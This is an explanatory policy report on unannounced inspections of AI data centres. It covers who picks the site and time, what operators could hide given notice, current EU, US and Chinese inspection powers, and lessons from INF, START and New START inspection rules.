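# Unannounced inspections of AI data centres: who should choose the site and the time

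## What is an unannounced inspection of an AI data centre, and what has to be decided?

An unannounced inspection of an AI data centre is a visit by outside inspectors that the operator learns of only when they arrive. The data centre is a building or campus that houses large numbers of AI chips. Arms control treaties have long provided for visits to missile bases, nuclear plants and chemical factories with little or no notice. Researchers who study how states could check an agreement on AI have proposed inspections of data centres too. An agreement that included them would have to settle who chooses the site and the time, as the older treaties did.

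Inspectors might begin by showing their credentials at the gate and asking to see the machine halls. They would count the servers, open a sample of them and count the chips inside. They would then compare the chips' serial numbers with a register the operator filled in earlier. Next, they would look for signs that somebody had opened the sealed cabinets or any monitoring devices installed by a previous team, such as power meters or taps on the cables between chips. Before leaving, they would copy the logs, which record what programs the chips ran and for how long, and compare them with the jobs the operator reported.

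AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need. "Compute" means either the capacity of those chips or the total number of operations a task uses, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run, the long computation that turns data into a finished model, uses an enormous number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators target compute rather than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect training because it needs physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

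Governments might want to limit or monitor the largest training runs because the resulting models could be dangerous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, name two of the dangers: models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and loss of human control over AI. They add that a state that holds back alone may give a rival an advantage, so it will probably want proof that the rival is holding back too. At present, governments have little such proof even about developers within their own borders. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

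An inspector's job depends on whether the site is declared, meaning that its owner or state has reported it to the inspecting body. At a declared site, inspectors check whether the reported uses account for everything the chips did. An undeclared site has to be found first. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list the tools a state can use to find one without the other side's permission: satellite and infrared images, power data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They also note that a state could hide a data centre by putting it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, building it inside a power plant where the electricity use looks normal, or spreading the chips over several smaller sites.

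The number of sites an inspectorate would have to cover depends on the threshold a treaty sets. Baker and colleagues take "large-scale" use to mean thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, used a different threshold for cloud providers' reports, covering clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. No treaty obliges a state to declare its AI data centres, so any world total is an estimate by outsiders. The number of sites above a fixed threshold would also rise quickly, because training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari.

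Deciding which countries the inspections should cover is also difficult. The United States and China make the most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, and a first agreement would presumably bind those two. But a company's chips may be in another country. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes new US restrictions aimed at Chinese organisations that rent capacity in data centres overseas. A list of sites worth visiting would therefore have to include some in third countries, whose governments would want a say.

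The terms used for inspections mix up two things, the amount of warning and the reason for the visit. An unannounced inspection gives no warning before arrival, while a short-notice inspection gives hours or a few days. A routine inspection follows a standing plan and implies no suspicion. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site where somebody suspects a breach, usually because another state has asked for it. A routine inspection can also be unannounced, and it has a diplomatic advantage over a challenge inspection because nobody has to make an accusation for inspectors to gain access.

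### What notice allows an operator to conceal

The value of surprise depends on what the rule forbids. Suppose a treaty caps the number of chips at a site and the operator has too many. To hide the surplus, staff must shut down racks, disconnect power, cabling and cooling, and move heavy cabinets onto lorries. With thousands of chips, that takes days. It also leaves empty floor positions and capped pipes, reduces electricity use, and creates traffic at the loading bay that a satellite may detect. A few hours' warning therefore helps the operator little.

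A rule about what the chips may run is much easier to cheat on. An engineer can stop a training job with one command, which idles the chips within seconds, and then start a permitted job. With a few hours' notice, she can also move the saved copies of the half-trained model to another site, edit the logs and agree with her colleagues on what to tell the inspectors. Even if the visit is unannounced, she can stop the job in the minutes it takes the inspectors to walk from the gate to the machine hall.

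Inspectors may well miss the training run. A cluster at the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 28 hours at full theoretical speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Real training runs are slower. At a third of full speed, the same cluster would take about three and a half days, or five weeks for a run ten times larger. Inspectors who come twice a year would miss most such runs. Such a visit is therefore mainly an audit of records, and surprise is useful mainly because it denies the operator the hours needed to falsify them.

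That makes the quality of the records decisive. Electricity records are the easiest to start with, since sites already meter their use and a utility's readings are harder for an operator to alter than its own files. Baker and colleagues describe a method that builds on such measurements, in which inspectors use sensors to estimate the site's total computing and compare it with what the declared jobs should have needed. If the chips worked hard for thirty days but the declared jobs would have taken eighteen, the operator has to explain the other twelve. In a full version, the inspectors would also re-run parts of the declared jobs to see whether they produce the claimed results.

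The method is coarse, and parts of it do not exist yet. Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Small training runs do not show up in the readings at all. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is a thousandth of the load on a campus drawing 150 megawatts. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity does better, and has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs where operators cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

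Logs kept by the chips themselves would be better evidence. Wasil and colleagues think inspections will probably need chips with some form of activity log to reveal forbidden training runs at all. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carried them. Until then, inspectors depend on meters, provider billing records and interviews with staff, and a day's warning would spoil several of these.

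All of this is based more on engineering judgement than on testing. Wasil and colleagues list red-team exercises, in which one group tries to cheat a verification scheme and another tries to detect the cheating, as future work.

### Six decisions behind every visit

Somebody has to decide what triggers an inspection, which site is inspected and when, who the inspectors are, how much they may see, and who judges what they found. An invented case shows why it matters who makes each decision. Two rival states, A and B, have agreed that nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. A company in A is training one without a licence in Hall 3 of a declared campus, and the run will take five weeks. A's government knows and would like the run to finish.

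1. *The trigger.* Suppose that A must agree that there are grounds for a visit. A whistleblower reports the run and B has power data that support the story. A calls the evidence insufficient, and nobody goes.

2. *The site.* If A chooses, it sends the inspectors to a different campus. They find every chip in its place and every log in order, and they report, truthfully, that they saw no breach.

3. *The time.* B has named the right campus, but A sets the date. The inspectors come in week seven, when the run is over and the company has moved the model and cleaned the logs.

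4. *The inspectors.* A may reject individual team members, and it rejects each one who knows how to read the records of a training cluster. The remaining team counts the chips. The number is correct, because the breach was never about the number.

5. *The access.* The right people arrive on the right day, and the company shows them Halls 1 and 2. It keeps Hall 3 closed on the ground that a customer's trade secrets are inside.

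Control of any one of these five powers is enough for A, even if an impartial body holds the other four. The sixth power, judging the findings, works differently. A panel friendly to A can call the findings inconclusive and drop the case, but by then the inspectors have copies of the logs, and B can use them to argue its case in public.

The five also differ in how easy they are to notice. Inspectors can see that a door is locked. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could define it as a breach of procedure. But a visit to the wrong campus, or one made two weeks late, gives nobody anything to object to. It produces a clean report, which is worse for B than no report. This is the strongest reason to worry about who chooses the site and time before arguing over how much access inspectors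 get once they arrive.

That does not mean B should hold these powers. If a rival could choose freely, it could send chip engineers week after week to the campus where A's best laboratory works and present the visits as verification, or time them to interrupt a product launch. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint can expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They suggest that several parties should have to approve the use of a monitoring tool that is also a means of enforcement. Wasil and colleagues class data centre inspections among the methods that need the consent of the state under suspicion. They leave to later research how an international institution should make its core decisions and how states should share power within it.

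### Does any such regime exist?

As of early December 2026, there is no international regime for unannounced inspections of AI data centres. In April, Ansari described the international proposals on compute as conceptual or in early negotiation. Since then, the closest thing to a negotiation has been the dialogue between the United States and China, whose announced contents do not include inspections.

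In Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established one. He also said Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposed discussions excluded export controls on AI chips, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

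In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing a testing method would not by itself let the other side check that a company used it. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), so for now it contains no limit on training that an inspector could verify.

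Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

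*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". An international secretariat that picks American sites would be hard to reconcile with the second statement, but a reciprocal arrangement between two governments might be compatible with it.

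The next session of the US–China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on the 3rd that Trump and Xi were to meet in December for the fourth time this year.

National governments have more power over the companies in their own countries. Chinese regulators, for example, can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

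## Which authorities can already enter a data centre without notice?

Several authorities can already enter a data centre without warning, but they go to check products, network security or staff safety. None appears to have a power designed to find out how much compute an AI company has used, or for what. American export officials come closest, because the goods they check include AI chips, but they can visit sites abroad only if the host government agrees.

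| Authority | Who picks the site | Notice or consent | What the power reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission, which picks a model and not a building | Reasoned request with a deadline | General-purpose AI models |
| Market surveillance authorities in EU countries | The authority | No notice; a country may require a court order | AI systems, as products |
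| US export officials abroad | The officials | Host government's consent | Exported chips and their users |
| US federal inspectors at home | The agency, usually under a neutral plan | Owner's consent or a warrant, with some exemptions | The subject of each law, such as workplace safety |
| Chinese police | The local public security body | No notice for visits in person | Network security |

### The European Union

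EU law divides the supervision of AI between national and EU authorities. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* assigns AI systems to national market surveillance authorities, which also take unsafe toys and appliances off the market. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A chatbot is a system, and the model that writes its answers is a general-purpose model.

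The AI Office starts by requesting documents and information in writing, which the Commission can demand under Article 91 of the AI Act. A company that doesn't respond or sends misleading information risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office cannot judge a company without knowing how it trained its models. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself.

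Before such an evaluation starts, the company knows which model the evaluators want to see and why. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Commission to state its reasons when it requests access and to set a period for providing it. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. They can have every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' activity, so the tests can stay secret from the company even though it knows about the evaluation.

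The Commission also picks the outside experts, from a standing list, an open call or its scientific panel. It must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it has no veto, so it could not remove the team's specialists as state A did in the invented case.

The rules on evaluations give no right to enter a building. The Regulation lists "infrastructure" as a form of access to a model, alongside programming interfaces and source code, so a company could argue that a remote login is enough. Evaluators who log in would see the model they asked for, but not a second model being trained in the next hall.

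Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, lets national authorities inspect sites without notice and enter premises that a firm uses for its business. Member states may require them to go through a court. The AI Act keeps these powers, and the European Commission's *Article 74* adds that authorities may use some of them remotely, including the power to carry out unannounced inspections.

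An authority that suspects a program for screening job applicants breaks the rules can choose the site and day of an inspection. If the seller runs the program in its own data centre, inspectors can probably enter that data centre. But they would be there to check a product, and the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, so they have no reason to visit for an unfinished training run.

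The AI Office has been able to use this right of entry in some cases. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) reproduces the original rule, which gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system if the same company developed both the system and the model behind it. These powers again apply to the finished system, and they cover most of the well-known chatbots.

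The EU amended the AI Act through the "Digital Omnibus" (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported a draft from the member states that would let the AI Office carry out physical inspections, with access to the "premises, documents, employees and data" of AI companies. The draft followed competition law, under which Commission officials can arrive unannounced at a company suspected of joining a cartel, copy its files and seal its rooms. If the adopted law kept that clause, the AI Office has a right of entry specific to AI companies. The draft alone shows only that governments were willing to consider such a right.

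The Omnibus postpones the obligations for high-risk AI systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises, so national inspectors have fewer rules to enforce for now. It does not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

### American checks on chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sends officers abroad on end-use checks to see whether exported goods reached the stated buyer and serve the stated purpose. BIS chooses which buyer to visit, but the host government has to agree because BIS officers have no right of entry in another country.

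Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls On China* (2022) describes reports that the Chinese government stalled checks by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by persistently refusing to schedule them on time. BIS responded in October 2022 with a policy described in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Under this policy, a sustained lack of cooperation by the host government is grounds for putting a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names.

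A BIS memorandum from the same day set the timetable. If a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts to move the company to the milder "Unverified List", and after another 60 days without a successful check, it starts to move the company to the Entity List. This puts real pressure on a company that depends on American chips, but it does little to keep inspections a surprise. A government can admit the officers on day 59 and still meet the deadline. By then, a five-week training run that was under way when the request arrived will have been over for more than three weeks, and the company will have had time to move several thousand chips.

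On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", that extends its controls on foreign data centres. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication while BIS collects comments for 60 days, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies from China or certain other countries.

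That amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is very roughly a hundredth of the cluster size at which President Biden's order would have required a report, so the rule covers fairly small rentals as well as the largest clusters. Spreading the chips over several buildings does not avoid the rule, because sites that work as one pooled resource count together, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

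The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes licences, customer records and monthly reports, but no new right to visit a site. Enforcement starts with the exporter, which must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that "red flag" before shipping anything. In effect, the exporter questions the data centre on the government's behalf, despite having an interest in completing the sale.

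The rule also removed one way of obtaining consent in advance. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had extended a programme for trusted buyers to include data centres. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024), an approved data centre could receive chips more quickly, but it might first have to give BIS details of its customers and security, and its host country had to give assurances. In assessing applicants to the general programme, BIS considers whether they agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

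An operator could trade access to its buildings for access to chips. The November rule abolished the data centre version and kept the general one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a similar trade within a country, where only developers who accept oversight could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield places inspections by regulators at a later stage, after companies have begun to report how their data centres are used.

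Other American measures avoid the need for a visit. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) requires independent testing in the United States to confirm what chips can do before they are exported to China. An overview on Mondaq (2026) describes a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported chips. Tracking would show if a chip had left its declared site, but not what it had computed there.

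The November rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. A court might conclude that BIS needed that bill. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Malaysia could use these disclosures to compile a list of sites to inspect, which BIS could not do without help from importers or the Malaysian government.

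### Warrants inside the United States

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The leading case on inspections began in 1975, when a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner asked whether anybody had complained about him. Nobody had; his firm had come up in the agency's selection process. He refused to let the inspector in.

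In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a business owner could refuse entry to a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. But it made such warrants easy to get, because the agency does not have to suspect the firm of anything. It can instead show a judge that it chose the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry and how often the agency wants to visit. The agency designs the plan, and the judge checks that officials have not singled out the firm. A random draw among AI data centres should pass this test comfortably, provided that Congress first passes a law for the inspectors to enforce.

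The Court thought inspections could still be a surprise, because a judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm. However, if the inspector seeks a warrant only after being refused entry, the firm has hours or days to prepare. It may not have replaced a missing guard rail by the time she returns, but a training run may have ended, so an AI inspectorate would want the warrant before the first visit.

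Some industries have weaker protection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court allowed inspectors to enter mines without a warrant under a federal law that requires at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines. The law told owners that inspectors would come and what standards they would apply, so the Court saw little that a warrant could add. *New York v. Burger* (1987) applied the same idea to a Brooklyn junkyard where police were looking for stolen cars. The Court set three conditions:

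- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law must tell the owner about the inspections and limit what officers may do, much as a warrant would.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) then narrowed the exemption. The city had let police demand hotel guest registers on the spot, and the Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. It counted only four closely regulated industries in its earlier cases (alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards). The majority held that hotels did not belong with them because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Hotels hold licences and follow hygiene rules, but the majority thought that if such ordinary regulation were enough, the exemption would cover almost every business.

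Data centres in general would probably fail for the same reason. They follow building codes and need permits for backup generators, but so do many other businesses. Most of what they host has nothing to do with training AI models. A power to search all of them without a warrant would expose the email and medical records of people whose data is stored there.

A narrower category would have a better chance of qualifying for the exemption from the warrant requirement. Congress could require a licence for training runs above a certain size, write detailed safety standards and fix the number of inspections each year. Licence holders would then be in much the same position as mine owners. The industry's newness need not rule this out, since in *Donovan v. Dewey* the Court gave nuclear power as an example of a dangerous industry that should not be denied the exemption merely because it was new.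 The government would still have to convince judges that the danger from training runs was real, and after *Patel* nobody can be confident that it would succeed. Inspectors could also arrive unannounced with a quick warrant based on a neutral inspection plan, so it seems unwise to build a regime that depends on the exemption.

Congress has already had to fit international inspectors into these rules, because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to visit American chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the US government first asks the plant's owner for consent, which the owner may refuse without giving a reason. The government can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner there to argue against it.

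An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but the government needs a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. That warrant requires probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a breach. The President can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

An AI treaty would run into the same problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. If China named a data centre in Texas and its owner refused entry, then under a law modelled on the chemical weapons law, American officials would have to persuade an American judge that the accusation had substance. A whistleblower's statement and matching power data might be enough, but China's demand alone would not. American law favours choosing sites by a neutral procedure over letting a rival choose them.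 If a random draw had picked the same data centre from a list of declared sites, the judge would only have to confirm that the draw followed the rules.

### Auditors and voluntary pledges

American states have mostly turned to reports and private auditors. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both duties involve producing documents, so officials can enforce them without visiting a data centre.

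Illinois has turned to audits and California to a registry of auditors, but neither measure by itself lets anyone enter a data centre without notice. A private auditor normally works under a contract with the company, which may also pay her, and arrives on a date both have agreed. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors. To send an auditor unannounced, a state would also have to give her a right to enter and give someone other than the company the right to choose the day.

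The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could turn away an unannounced inspector without breaking any law.

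A pledge by two AI companies may be more useful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator who is in the company every day does not need to arrive unannounced. If she could see the job schedule of every cluster, she might notice a forbidden run in its first week. But she would be there by invitation, and the company could limit what she sees or withdraw the invitation.

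### China

Chinese inspectors do not need a court warrant. The Ministry of Public Security's *Provisions on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Organs* (2018) gave the police power to inspect internet companies, including providers of data centre services. At least two officers had to show their police credentials and an inspection notice from a public security body at county level or above. They could then enter the machine rooms, question the staff and copy records.

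Chinese police chose the site themselves. They had to announce the time and scope before testing a company's systems remotely, but the Provisions set no such condition for visits in person, so officers could arrive at a data centre without notice.

The officers checked network security, for instance whether the company kept the required user logs and protected its systems against intrusion. They might well notice several thousand AI chips in a machine room, but the Provisions set no limit on training for them to check against. The cyberspace authorities, which regulate online content and public AI services, can inspect training data and algorithms. That power rests on the Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), which concern services for the public, so it would not obviously cover a model that a laboratory trains for its own use.

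China also has experience with choosing inspection sites by lot. Since 2015 the State Council, the country's cabinet, has promoted "double random" inspection, in which market regulators draw both the companies and the inspectors at random and publish the results. This makes it harder for an official to harass a company or warn a friend. Extending the method to AI data centres would require little new law, but the inspectors would still answer to the Chinese government. The US government would therefore have little reason to trust them if they reported no violations, and the Chinese government would presumably feel the same about American inspectors.

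## How did rival states choose which of each other's sites to inspect?

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, did not trust each other's inspectors, so each sent its own under three nuclear treaties. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, START I of 1991 cut long-range nuclear weapons, and New START continued those limits from 2011 to 2026. Under each treaty, the two governments first agreed on a list of facilities. The inspecting side then chose sites from the list without having to give a reason or win a vote, up to a yearly limit on visits.

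Limiting inspections to an agreed list was a large concession. In the INF talks, the United States at first demanded inspections of any site at any time. It dropped the demand in 1987, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it, partly because American intelligence agencies and weapons makers did not want Soviet teams in their own buildings. START I included "suspect-site" inspections, but these too could take place only at facilities on an agreed list, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Each suspect-site inspection also counted towards the quota for ordinary checks. If a site was on neither treaty's list, the other side had to rely on satellites and spies.

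### A New START inspection, hour by hour

If an American team wants to inspect a Russian missile base, the United States has to notify Russia at least 32 hours before the team lands, but it does not have to say which base the team will visit. If the notice goes out at 8 a.m. on Monday, the team can land as early as 4 p.m. on Tuesday.

NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the detailed rules for the next steps. The team leader has four hours after landing to name the base in writing, so the Russians may not learn of the choice until 8 p.m. on Tuesday. From 9 p.m. at the latest, staff at the base may not take away missiles, mobile launchers or any closed vehicle large enough to hide one. They also may not open silo doors that were shut, or start to fit or remove warheads.

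Russia then has to bring the team to the base within 24 hours of the naming deadline, by 8 p.m. on Wednesday. By that time the country has had up to 60 hours' warning, but the base has had 24, with 23 of them under the freeze.

At the base, the Americans also choose which missile to check. The Russian escorts first state how many warheads each deployed missile carries, and the team leader then picks one, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The Russians must give a figure for every missile before they know which one the Americans will check, so the inspection could expose any false figure.

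This order would suit an AI data centre. The operator would first hand over a full list of the jobs each cluster had run, and the inspectors would then pick which ones to re-run.

The freeze would be harder to copy at data centres, because New START allows an hour before it begins, which is ample time to stop a job and delete its logs. A ban on deleting records would probably need equipment that continuously copies the logs to sealed storage, so that the copies would survive if the operator deleted the originals after the inspectors named the site.

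The arrival airport can also reveal which site inspectors have chosen. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to land at the entry point closest to their target, and the Soviet Union had only two, Moscow and Irkutsk, according to the inspection protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet officials could therefore tell from the notice which part of the country to prepare.

### Quotas and other limits on the inspecting side

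| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before landing | 16 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Site named after landing | 4 to 24 hours | 4 to 24 hours | Within 4 hours |
| Team at the site after naming | Within 9 hours | Within 9 hours, or 24 at some bases for mobile missiles | Within 24 hours |
| Short-notice visits a year | 20, then 15, then 10 | 28 | 18 |

The table leaves out the first round of visits under the INF Treaty and START I, when the two sides checked each other's opening declarations and followed slightly different rules. It also leaves out START I's visits to new facilities and to mobile missiles returning from exercises, which had no fixed yearly number.

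The INF quota fell from 20 visits a year for the first three years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, to 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for another five. The START I figure is the sum of 15 visits to check declared data, 10 to count warheads and three to facilities that had closed.

The yearly quota fell from 28 visits under START I to 18 under New START, but the two figures count different things. START I had nine types of inspection and New START had two, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes. In a single "Type One" visit to a base, inspectors now both checked the declared data and counted warheads. Each side had ten of these visits a year, plus eight "Type Two" visits to places such as storage and repair sites. The Obama administration also pointed out that START I had covered about 70 facilities in the former Soviet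 Union, while New START covered about 35. The quota therefore rose from 0.4 visits per facility a year to 0.5.

A fixed quota would work less well for AI data centres, because their number is growing. Eighteen visits a year would reach each of 36 declared sites every two years on average, but with 144 sites the average would be every eight years.

START I also limited how much the inspecting side could burden a single facility. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a side could make no more than two visits of the same type to any one facility each year. A similar cap would stop a rival from sending its engineers to the same AI laboratory every week.

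The inspected state could not use up the other's quota of visits by emptying a site. If a team had asked to count warheads at a submarine base and the escorts reported that no armed missiles were there, the team leader had an hour to decide whether to go anyway, name another site served by the same airport, or fly home without losing a visit. An AI treaty would need a similar rule in case the inspected state said a data centre was shut for maintenance when inspectors arrived.

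The host also could not weaken the team by rejecting its specialists, as state A did in the invented case. Under START I, it could object to an inspector only if that person faced criminal charges on its territory, had been convicted of a crime or had been expelled.

Once inside, however, the inspectors could do very little. The New START annex at NTI lists their equipment in detail, including ten flashlights and two pocket calculators. They could not take photographs themselves, so if something looked odd, they asked an escort to photograph it with the host's camera.

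The test for a suspicious object on a missile was just as narrow. If the Russians said an object beside the warheads was not nuclear, an escort measured the natural background radiation twice and averaged the readings. He set the limit at that average plus four times its square root, so a background of 100 counts gave a limit of 140. If the object's average reading was at or below the limit, both sides accepted that it was not nuclear. The Americans learned whether the object was nuclear, but almost nothing about the missile's design.

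Under New START, inspectors saw the same few things at every base, so they gained little by choosing a base for the wrong reasons. This is a large part of why two hostile states could let each other choose freely. Data centres have no equally narrow test yet. An inspector who reads job logs to look for a forbidden training run may also learn how a company trains its permitted models, so a rival's choice of site would matter more.

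Even the nine hours that the INF Treaty allowed between the naming of a site and the inspectors' arrival would be too long for a data centre. Most of that time went on travel. The treaty avoided this delay at missile plants by letting each side keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's plants, where they watched the gate permanently. Inspectors who lived near a cluster of data centres could reach any of them within an hour or so, and the operators would not know which one they would visit.

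### Three inspections or seven?

The size of an inspection quota can determine whether states reach a treaty. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

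In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet colleague that this would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. In early 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, but Khrushchev refused to go above three.

Neither number came from a calculation that both sides accepted. The Americans first asked for about 20 inspections a year because they wanted to visit a fixed share of the unexplained tremors, and they asked for fewer as seismologists got better at identifying earthquakes. The figure of seven was also a guess at what the Senate would approve. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his ministers to accept three as a favour to Kennedy and could not go back to them for more.

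The two sides never closed the gap of four visits. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, which continued for decades. The number of visits was not the only obstacle, as the two sides had also not settled how large an area a team could search. But with no agreed way to work out the number, they could argue only from what each leader could win support for at home. Negotiators on AI would do better to agree first on a formula, such as a share of the declared sites, and use it to calculate the number.

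### Sharing out the visits among allies

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did use a formula to set how many inspections each state had to accept, a number diplomats call a passive quota. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. After the first few years, each state's annual quota was 15% of its "objects of verification". An object was usually a military unit, such as a regiment. A country with 200 objects had to accept 30 inspections a year.

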